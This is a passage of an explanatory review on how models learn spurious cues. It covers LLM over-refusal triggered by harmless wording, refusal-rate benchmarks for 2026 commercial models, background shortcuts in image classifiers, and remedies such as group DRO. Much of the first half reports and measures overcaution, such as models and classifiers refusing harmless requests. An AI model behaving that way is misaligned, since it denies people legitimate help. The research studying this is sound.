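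Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to harmless wording inside the harmful requests in the training data. In their example, a user wants help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. The deception is the core feature because it makes refusal the right label. But the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" accompany the refusal just as reliably. Training raises the probability of a refusal given the whole request, and the data doesn't mark which words justified it.

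A rat that fears a tone and a model that refuses to help with a video have both learned to respond to something that merely accompanied the harm. The comparison is only about behaviour, not about whether a model feels anything.

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with one of two collections of prompts. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand in 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench in 2024 by having a language model generate about 80,000 such prompts and several models check that they were harmless. The hardest 1,319 make up OR-Bench-Hard. Because models did the checking, some of those prompts may deserve a refusal.

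The cue in these prompts is often an alarming word, such as "kill" in "how to kill a Python process" (stop a running program). Replacing "kill" with "thank" would make many harmful requests harmless, so the word is a necessary cue, like "not" in Joshi and colleagues' sentence pairs and unlike "create a video". A model that ignored the word altogether would miss real threats.

### Refusal triggers

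Xue and colleagues define a "refusal trigger" as what remains of a harmful training request after the harmful intent is removed. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harmless events in each request, then rewrite the request with the fewest changes that would remove the harm. They kept the new version only if GPT-4o would answer it, and otherwise tried again. For example, a request about breaking into an office filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally and securely.

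GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels of distance from the original. Level 1 kept every object and action and changed only the phrasing. Level 2 could drop one object or action, and Level 3 could drop any number. At Level 3, the request no longer mentioned the cabinet and was about safely obtaining documents from an office.

They tested all four versions on a variant of Meta's Llama 3 that someone had already altered to refuse very little. One fine-tuning run used only refusals, and the other weighted refusals at 20% and answers to harmless requests at 80%.

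| Requests refused | Before fine-tuning | After refusals alone | After refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Level 1 | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Level 2 | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Level 3 | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The 100% refusal rate doesn't show that the triggers caused the refusals, because a model that sees only refusals can fit its training data perfectly by refusing everything. In Rescorla's terms, there was no contingency, since a refusal was as certain without the cue as with it. The last column is better evidence because that model had also seen harmless requests with answers. It still refused 71% of the triggers, and it refused less often as the wording moved away from the training requests, much as fear falls along a generalization gradient.

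Llama 2, an older Meta model, showed a similar drop in refusals from triggers to rewordings when fine-tuned with a method that puts a few words of agreement before each refusal. With harmless examples mixed in, it refused 66.94% of the triggers and 31.73% of the Level 3 rewordings. Part of the drop existed before this fine-tuning, when Llama 2 refused 22.18% of the triggers and 3.21% of the Level 3 rewordings, presumably because Meta had already trained it to refuse harmful requests.

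Xue and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the fine-tuned Llama 2. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state. For each prompt in Koala, a set of ordinary user requests, they took the hidden state at the end of the prompt and measured how similar its direction was to that of each trigger's hidden state, averaging over all layers from the fifteenth onward. They then compared each prompt with its 5, 10, 15 or 20 closest triggers. The prompts the model refused were closer to the triggers than the prompts it answered.

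This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. By the later layers, the hidden state at the end of a request probably already reflects whether the model will refuse. Two requests that the model is about to refuse may have similar hidden states for that reason alone.

### Changing what the wording predicts

Generic harmless examples do little to weaken a trigger because they rarely mention filing cabinets, so the trigger's wording still predicts refusal almost perfectly in the training data. Xue and colleagues therefore used the triggers themselves, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless examples. Filing cabinets now appear in both refused and answered requests, and only the mention of a break-in distinguishes the two. This changes the training distribution, as balancing groups does in image data.

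They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a generic collection of instructions and answers. For the Llama 3 variant, the results were:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | With generic examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, refused | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench, refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Grade-school maths, refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
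| Database questions, refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard, refused | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful requests answered, range over three tests | 80–86% | 0–1.4% | 2.1–8.0% |

The matched examples removed nearly all the refusals of maths questions, but they also led the model to answer a few more harmful requests. They worked less well on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the model still refused more than half of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard.

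The paper also claims that models refuse less after fine-tuning with matched examples than before it, but its own results contradict this. All five refusal rates in the table are higher after this fine-tuning. The same is true of a Qwen2.5 variant, apart from a tie at 0% on maths. In further experiments with two other training methods, only two of ten rates were lower than before fine-tuning. The claim was also unlikely, since the two models in the main experiment had answered at least 78% of harmful requests in every test before fine-tuning, which left few refusals to remove.

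The 95.75% figure for maths questions is strange in a different way, because 22,000 answered requests should teach a model that it may answer a sum. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Llama 3 on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Their model refused about 41% of OR-Bench-Hard, while Xue and colleagues' model with generic examples refused 99.85%. The training recipe therefore probably explains some of the failure of generic data, and the size of the improvement may not carry over to other recipes.

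A smaller comparison by Xue and colleagues is more convincing because the harmless data differed mainly in how closely they resembled the harmful requests. Close matching reduced over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe. Replacing the matched examples with the Level 2 rewordings raised refusals on Koala from 21.11% to 54.56% and lowered the share of harmful requests that the model answered on one test from 7.95% to 3.46%. With the Level 3 rewordings, the figures were 60.34% and 4.23%.

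### Stock apologies

The form of the refusals in the training data matters as well. Most of them open with a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and continue with a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only the form of the refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

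| Refusals in the training data | XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 39% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

A rationale that names the action might begin "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "This kind of behaviour is illegal". Removing the statement slightly increased the share of harmful prompts that the model answered. On four tests that include attempts to get around a model's safety training, the average was about the same without the statement (20%) as with it (21%).

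One plausible explanation is that a model writes its answer one piece at a time, and a fixed opening makes the first piece very easy to predict from a single alarming word. A rationale varies with the request, so the model has to use more of the request to predict it. Moving the statement to the end of the refusal raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 60%. Keeping it at the start but wording it in fifteen different ways raised the share to 55%. The effect doesn't depend on an apology, since the model answered only 44% of the prompts when Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale.

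They also tied refusal to single words. In the rationale-only data, they added the statement only where the request contained one chosen word, which affected about 51 of the 256 examples. They then tested the model on 50 harmless requests containing that word. The share answered fell from 88% to 72% with "shoot" and from 64% to 52% with "steal". For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the chosen word was any of the other four, so most of that drop did not depend on choosing "money". For "kill" it fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three requests.

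Stock refusals may be becoming less common in deployed models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) finds that 72% of 144 GPT-4o refusals that gave no reason were identical, while newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

### Why the refusals rise together

Lu and colleagues followed the probability of refusal during fine-tuning and found that it rose for harmful requests and harmless look-alikes together. Even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms, it reached about 10% for a time. Their explanation is that training on a refusal of one request, *x*, changes the chance that the model refuses another, *x*′, roughly in proportion to a similarity *K*:

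Δ*P*(refusal | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*)

*K* measures how similar the two requests' gradients are, where a gradient is the direction in which training on a request would move the model's weights. If the directions are similar, teaching the model to refuse one request also teaches it to refuse the other. *K* was high between harmful requests and their look-alikes, and it stayed high throughout ordinary safety fine-tuning.

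The proposed remedy adds a stage of contrastive learning before ordinary safety fine-tuning. This stage uses 250 harmless XSTest prompts and 500 harmful prompts. It pushes the two groups' hidden states apart at a middle layer and pulls together those within each group. In Llama 3, this raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered from 59% to 85%, while the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 93% to 91%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share answered rose from 34% to 71%, and the share of safe responses fell from 95% to 94%. XSTest scores also rose, but the harmless training prompts came from XSTest. Llama 3 also lost some general knowledge, with accuracy on one set of science questions falling from 56% to 51%.

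Simply adding the XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data, with helpful answers, left Llama 3 at 59% on OR-Bench-Hard. Xue and colleagues succeeded with 248 matched examples. The XSTest prompts may have worked less well because they made up only about 1% of the training data and resembled harmful requests in general, not the particular ones the model was learning to refuse.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a reason why correctly labelled look-alikes may not be enough. Let *m* be the log-probability of refusing a look-alike minus the log-probability of answering it. One small training step on harmful requests changes *m* by about

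Δ*m* ≈ η ⟨*g*(refuse) − *g*(answer), *g*(harmful)⟩

Here η is the step size, and *g*(harmful) is the combined gradient from the harmful requests. *g*(refuse) and *g*(answer) are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse or answer the look-alike, and the angle brackets measure how closely two gradients align. In Llama 2, *g*(harmful) aligned more with *g*(refuse) than with *g*(answer), so the step made the model more likely to refuse the look-alike. The gradients from harmful requests also pointed in similar directions and added up, while those from look-alikes were scattered.

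Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, removes the part of each look-alike's update that lies along the main directions of the gradients from harmful requests. It also separates the hidden states, as Lu and colleagues' method does. Chen and colleagues report a relative reduction in over-refusal of up to 14.03% compared with the next-best method, without a loss of safety.

### Refusal rates in 2026

The models in these experiments are small and mostly old. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models in August 2026. Two models from other companies judged each reply, which counted as a refusal only if both agreed that it was one. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts, and StrongREJECT is a set of harmful prompts.

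| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refusals it wrote | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, including blocked prompts | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
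| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

XSTest no longer separates these models, but the other two sets of harmless requests still do. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, but Gemini 3 Flash does well on both kinds of request, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

Opus 5 has two rows because a separate program, called a classifier, blocks some prompts before the model can finish a reply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. That description fits the refusals the model writes itself, but nearly three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard come from the classifier, and a user's harmless request fails in either case.

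Jordan's comparison also casts some doubt on the earlier figures, because Xue and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. Over all of Jordan's prompts, that method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges gave it 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. The method underestimated Opus 5's refusal rate, giving 7.0% when the judges found 11.5%.

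An average refusal rate can hide large differences between subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts in 91.7% of trials, although the test used only 12 prompts, with five trials each. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of 1,490 requests about laboratory procedures. Over-refusal can also be mistaken for ignorance. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, the model missed 258 medical exam questions, 215 of which all three comparison models answered correctly. The paper attributes most of the shortfall to refusals.

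Some newer models still refuse harmless requests. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models can simulate environments in text, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41.36% of items and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 40.93%, though these are over-refusals only where the items are harmless. A clearer case comes from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, in which Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless choices between a sure payoff and a gamble. Opus 5.5 refused at a very high rate. The researchers suggest that the newest models may be moving towards extremes, with some so averse to risk that they over-refuse and others considering only the average payoff.

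### When the cue is worth refusing on

Refusing requests that contain a cue can still be sensible when most of those requests are harmful. In an invented example, a phrase appears in 80% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Two services each receive a million requests. One attracts a lot of abuse, and the other is a general assistant.

| | Service that attracts abuse | General assistant |
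|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests with the phrase | 240,000 | 800 |
| Harmless requests with the phrase | 14,000 | 19,980 |
| Cue reliability | 94.5% | 3.8% |
| Harmless refusals per harmful request stopped | 0.06 | 25 |

The phrase appears in the same share of harmful requests in both services, and in the same small share of harmless ones. The services differ only in how many of their requests are harmful, which lowers the cue's reliability from 94.5% in the first to 3.8% in the second. A safety dataset in which the phrase nearly always comes with a refusal resembles the first service. If a model learns from that dataset to refuse requests containing the phrase and is then used as a general assistant, most of the requests it refuses for this reason will be harmless.

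The general assistant should refuse on the phrase alone only if answering a harmful request does more than 25 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one, by the same threshold used for fleeing a rustle. That seems unlikely for a request about filing cabinets, but it may well be true for help with a serious cyberattack. Anthropic openly makes this kind of choice in its documentation for Fable 5.1, accepting that the model's cyber classifiers will block some harmless uses in exchange for a wider safety margin.

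A chat model can read the whole request before it answers, whereas an animal that hears a rustle may have no time to look. If the text makes the purpose clear, as with the balloon, a model that refuses because of one word ignores information it could easily use. But a security engineer and a thief can send the same question word for word, and a model can't learn to tell them apart from the wording. The developer then has to rely on evidence from outside the request, such as who the user is, or accept that the model will either refuse the engineer or help the thief.

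## Image classifiers that read the background

In photographs, the background usually plays the part that an alarming word plays in text. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a real case of the cow on the beach, using a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service's top label was "cow", with 99% confidence. For cows on a shore, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture, its top labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

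Because a few photographs are weak evidence, "Recognition in Terra Incognita" also reports a larger test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region.

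| Test pictures | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removes most of the scenery, and it more than halved the error in both columns. But the network still made over twice as many errors at new locations, so scenery can't be the whole explanation. New locations also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, and a crop still includes some ground around the animal.

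The location is also a useful cue because each camera recorded its own mix of species, so a network that recognises the place can narrow down the animal. This helps ecologists as long as the cameras stay where they are, but makes the network less accurate once they are moved. Researchers still use these pictures to test how well classifiers work in new regions. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs them with photographs from the African savanna.

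In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to isolate the effect of the background. They cut birds out of photographs along their outlines and pasted them onto scenes of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). Seabirds and waterfowl counted as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

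A network trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.0% accuracy but only 63.7% on its worst group. A rule that used only the background would have scored 95% on average and 0% on the worst group, so the network was also using the bird.

### What backgrounds predict

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how useful backgrounds are for classifying ordinary photographs. They used ImageNet, a large labelled collection that has long been the standard test for image classifiers, and sorted part of it into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They then removed the objects and trained networks on the backgrounds alone. These networks labelled 40–50% of pictures correctly, including ordinary photographs with the object present, compared with 11% for random guessing.

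To find out how much accuracy depends on the background, they cut out objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The results for ResNet-50, a widely used network design, were:

| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Background only | 43.6% |

The first drop, of 6.4 points, comes mostly from the cutting and pasting. The second, of 14.3 points, is the accuracy lost when the background no longer carries information about the class. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet lost only 6.0 points at the same step. Xiao and colleagues found that neither the larger dataset nor the finer classes explained much of the difference.

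They also report that a network needed the background for about 35% of pictures, meaning that it classified the original correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. That figure is probably too high, because the pasting itself causes some of those errors. When they searched many backgrounds for one that would make the network misclassify an object, they found one for 87.5% of objects. This figure is a worst case, since the backgrounds were chosen to fool the network.

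More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. A network can therefore get better at using the background without depending on it more.

### When the object is hard to see

How much weight a background deserves depends on how clearly the object shows. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, pasture is nine times as likely behind a cow as behind a camel, and desert is the reverse. If shape and background are independent given the animal, the odds multiply:

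odds of cow = (odds from shape) × (odds from background)

For a clear picture of a cow, the odds from shape might be 99 to 1. For a blurred one, they might be 3 to 2. The probability that the animal is a cow is then:

| Picture | Shape alone | With pasture | With desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 99.9% | 92% |
| Blurred | 60% | 93% | 14% |

The background never changes the answer when the picture is clear, but it decides the answer when the picture is blurred. It should, because a background that indicates the right animal 90% of the time is better evidence than a shape that does so 60% of the time. The same reasoning applies when the animal is tiny in the frame or half hidden by a bush, but it doesn't excuse the tagging service's mistake, because any person could see the cow it missed.

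Unclear pictures are common. Beery and colleagues list darkness, motion blur, distance, camouflage, vegetation in the way, and animals so close that only part of the body fits in the frame. Biologists who can't identify an animal in one frame look through the neighbouring frames. A classifier can do something similar by taking its most confident answer from the whole sequence, which reduced the error at new locations from 41.0% to 34.5%. Unlike scenery, which may not remain useful when the camera moves, neighbouring frames still provide useful context.

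### Bird feeders without birds

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger a class when the object is absent. Its main example is the hummingbird feeder. A classifier can reasonably be slightly more confident that an image shows a hummingbird when a feeder is present, but the feature is harmful if the classifier labels an empty feeder "hummingbird". Murali and colleagues used "harmful" differently, for cues that are easier to learn than the core feature.

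They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such features, in five steps:

1. They took a network trained to resist tiny alterations to its input. Maximising a class score in such a network produces recognisable shapes, whereas in an ordinary network it produces noise.
2. For each class, they broke the score into components along which its training pictures varied most. The score is then a constant plus the sum of the components' contributions.
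3. Starting from a plain grey image, they adjusted the pixels to increase one component at a time. They kept the ten components per class whose images gave the highest confidence in the class.
4. A person looked at each of these images, at the five training pictures with the highest values of that component, and at heat maps of the regions responsible. The component counted as spurious if all of them pointed to something other than the object.
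5. A second person checked the results.

The first person needed about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The search found 322 harmful features in 233 classes, including graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus leaves for koalas and jets of water for fireboats. Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained one of these features but not the object. Four networks, three of them ordinary, labelled empty feeders as hummingbirds. They gave the same label to some photographs of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

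Test accuracy doesn't reveal this because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. In the training set, hummingbird feeders appear only in pictures labelled "hummingbird". If the same is true of the test set, relying on the feeder can only raise the score. When Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the spurious components' positive contributions from the class scores, their network's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. This was partly because the cropped test pictures of classes such as "puck" often don't show the object, and the network had been classifying those pictures correctly from the ice rink or other surroundings.

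The Spurious ImageNet test set measures the problem directly, with 75 feature-only photographs for each of 100 features. The score is the probability that a classifier is more confident in the class when shown a real picture of it than when shown a feature-only photograph, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The network used in the search scored 0.63. Stronger networks trained only on the standard ImageNet classes scored between 0.80 and 0.88, and networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet mostly scored around 0.9. The larger version has classes for some of the cues themselves, such as bird feeders, which gives a network a better label for them. The photographs were chosen because at least two of four networks had misclassified them, so the scores are useful for comparing networks but don't show how often such errors occur in everyday use.

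How much harm the shortcut does depends on what people photograph. In a family album, most pictures of a feeder probably exist because a bird was on it, so the shortcut causes few errors. If a camera watches a feeder all day to count visits, the classifier would report a hummingbird in every frame, including those with no bird.

### Questions about pictures

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and developers train them on far more varied data than any of the classifiers above. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models still rely on spurious features. They started from a model's mistakes rather than guessing which cues might matter. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrong, and the researchers asked it which of those errors a spurious cue might explain. It flagged 1,717, and human reviewers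 accepted 194 of them.

For each of the 194 cases, they generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. If the question was about the weather, for example, both sets might show a sunny day, but in one set people would carry umbrellas. They kept a case only if the cue reduced the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. That left 124 cases, each with one original picture and ten generated ones containing the cue.

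None of the 15 models tested did better than chance on the original pictures. Guessing would score 40.7%, and the best two models scored 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The scores on the original pictures are low in large part because those pictures were chosen from ones that had already fooled GPT-4o. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. On those, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

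Yang and colleagues studied whether training on some spurious correlations helps models handle others. They fine-tuned two small models on about 70% of the cases and tested them on cases with different cues.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
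| Original misleading pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated and ordinary | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Training on generated misleading pictures roughly doubled accuracy on cues the models had not been trained on, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to avoid shortcuts and attend to the whole scene, and that they had needed those shortcuts for ordinary questions.

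The same figures could also be explained by a model learning to reject the obvious answer. A model could do well on the misleading pictures this way, because the answer that the most prominent cue suggests is always wrong. But its accuracy would fall on ordinary pictures, where the obvious answer is usually right. The test doesn't distinguish the two explanations, and both predict the smaller loss with mixed training data. Adding a warning about misleading cues to GPT-4o's prompt raised its score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only two points.

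### Patterns that people can't see

Unlike feeders and umbrellas, some cues that classifiers use are invisible to people. These cues are closely connected with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the alterations often change real patterns that help to predict the label. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws in the classifier, caused by too little data or by the geometry of high-dimensional inputs.

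In their terms, a feature *f* is useful if it correlates with the label *y*, which is +1 or −1 in the simplest case:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

It is robust if the correlation stays positive even after an opponent has made the worst permitted alteration δ to each image:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but fails when they are altered in certain ways. Ordinary training rewards usefulness and ignores robustness, so it does not favor an ear over an invisible texture that predicts the label equally well.

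To test this, they built a training set in which only non-robust features should predict the right class. They chose another class for each picture, altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it that class, and labelled it accordingly. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, the altered pictures look clearly mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this dataset and tested the network on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

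| Training set | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call every real dog a cat. The new network still labelled 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, over four times the rate of guessing. It must have learned patterns in the alterations that also occur in unaltered pictures of cats.

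A cue that no person would use can therefore be reliable on new pictures from the same source. These patterns seem to be spurious features by the causal definition, but unlike grass, they don't fail whenever the scenery changes. They have been shown to fail when someone alters the image on purpose. The experiment doesn't show whether they hold in pictures from a different source, because the normal test images came from the same datasets.

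Critics questioned how much the result explains. Gabriel Goh pointed out that when the new class is random, the alterations may leave a trace of visible features that match the new label, and he found that these could account for a small amount of the accuracy. That objection doesn't apply when the new class is fixed, because the visible features then strongly predict the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are artefacts of one classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

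*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the relabelling result but distinguishes the two kinds of adversarial example, calling those that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights "adversarial bugs". This seems the right way to settle the dispute, because the relabelling experiment proves that some of the patterns are real but doesn't measure what share of adversarial examples depends on them.

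### Balancing the groups and training for the worst one

When developers know the spurious feature, they can train the model not to rely on it. For Waterbirds, they first sort the training pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The percentages imply roughly 3,500 landbirds on land, 1,060 waterbirds on water and 180 landbirds on water, plus the 56 waterbirds on land.

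Group-balanced training draws equally often from each of the four groups. Each image of a waterbird on land then appears about 60 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. Half of the birds on each background are now waterbirds, so the background doesn't predict the type of bird, and the network has to use the bird itself.

Balancing equalises how often the network trains on each group, but some groups may still be harder to learn. Worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues call group DRO, instead looks for the model whose highest average loss in any group is as low as possible. (The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is.) It works as follows:

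1. Give every group *g* the same weight, *q*(*g*).
2. Draw a picture from one group and compute the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model in the usual way, but scale the update by the group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

With η = 0.01, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight by about 2% before rescaling, while a loss of 0.1 raises it by 0.1%. Weight therefore shifts toward the group with the highest loss.

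This fails if the network memorises its training data. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, no group stands out as the worst, even if the network does badly on new pictures from one of them. On CelebA, the celebrity faces, worst-group training with the usual settings reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, exactly the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by stopping training early or by heavily penalising large weights in the network. They also gave small groups extra priority, because a network memorises those most easily. With these changes, the average and worst-group accuracies were:

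| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group-balanced | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, worst-group training lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so waterbirds on land count for only about 1% of it, and even a large improvement on them barely changes it. As with the coloured digits, the shortcut helps on pictures that resemble the training set, so worst-group training is worth the lower average only where birds in unusual places are common or important not to miss. On the sentence pairs, balancing was the worst choice by both measures, so it is not always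 a safe compromise.

Both methods need a group label for every training picture, but the labels can be imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with labels for "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty.

Later methods have improved little on the Waterbirds result. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses an image generator to put each bird in four new scenes, trains the network to represent the same bird similarly in all of them, and finishes with worst-group training. In the paper's comparison, worst-group accuracy was 92.5% with this method, 91.6% with worst-group training alone, and 88.4% with DDB, a 2025 method that also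 uses generated images. The gain over worst-group training alone is within the variation between runs. The gain was much larger on MetaShift, another test of misleading context, where worst-group accuracy rose from 67.1% to 81.7%.

Yadav and colleagues also report an average accuracy of 95.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.6% for ordinary training. But ordinary training scored 97.0% in the original paper, so this result may not mean that models can be made robust without losing average accuracy. The newer averages may give more weight to birds on mismatched backgrounds, in which case they aren't comparable with the original ones.

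Waterbirds has also become an easy test. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) introduces a harder one, made from generated pictures of four dog breeds. In its hardest version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. In the test, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds. With a small network, ordinary training scored 47.0%, worst-group training 52.8%, and the best of six methods 58.3%. With a larger network, none of the methods exceeded 70%. Reweighting can do little here without new photographs or generated images, because the training set contains no bulldogs in deserts.

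## Which of two agreeing cues a model learns

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that distinguishes program code from prose, and in the training set all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. A classifier that detects Spanish would label every training example correctly, and so would one that detects code. In the coloured-digit example, colour was more reliable than shape in training, so the data favoured the colour rule. Here the two cues are equally reliable, so the data favour neither, and code is the core feature only because the developer intended the classifier to detect code.

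Which cue a classifier learns makes no difference while the two cues agree, but one that has learned to detect Spanish instead of code will misclassify all Spanish prose and all English code. The training data don't determine which cue the model learns, so that depends on the tendencies of the model and the training method.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule suggests that a learner may favour the more noticeable of two equally predictive cues. If a tone and a light always occur together before a shock, each trial strengthens both cues' associations with the shock in proportion to their salience, or how noticeable they are. With a salience of 0.3 for the tone and 0.1 for the light, they end with strengths of 0.75 and 0.25, although both predict the shock perfectly. Neural networks also favour some cues over equally good ones, but it is less obvious what makes a cue salient for a network.

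### Simple cues and large ones

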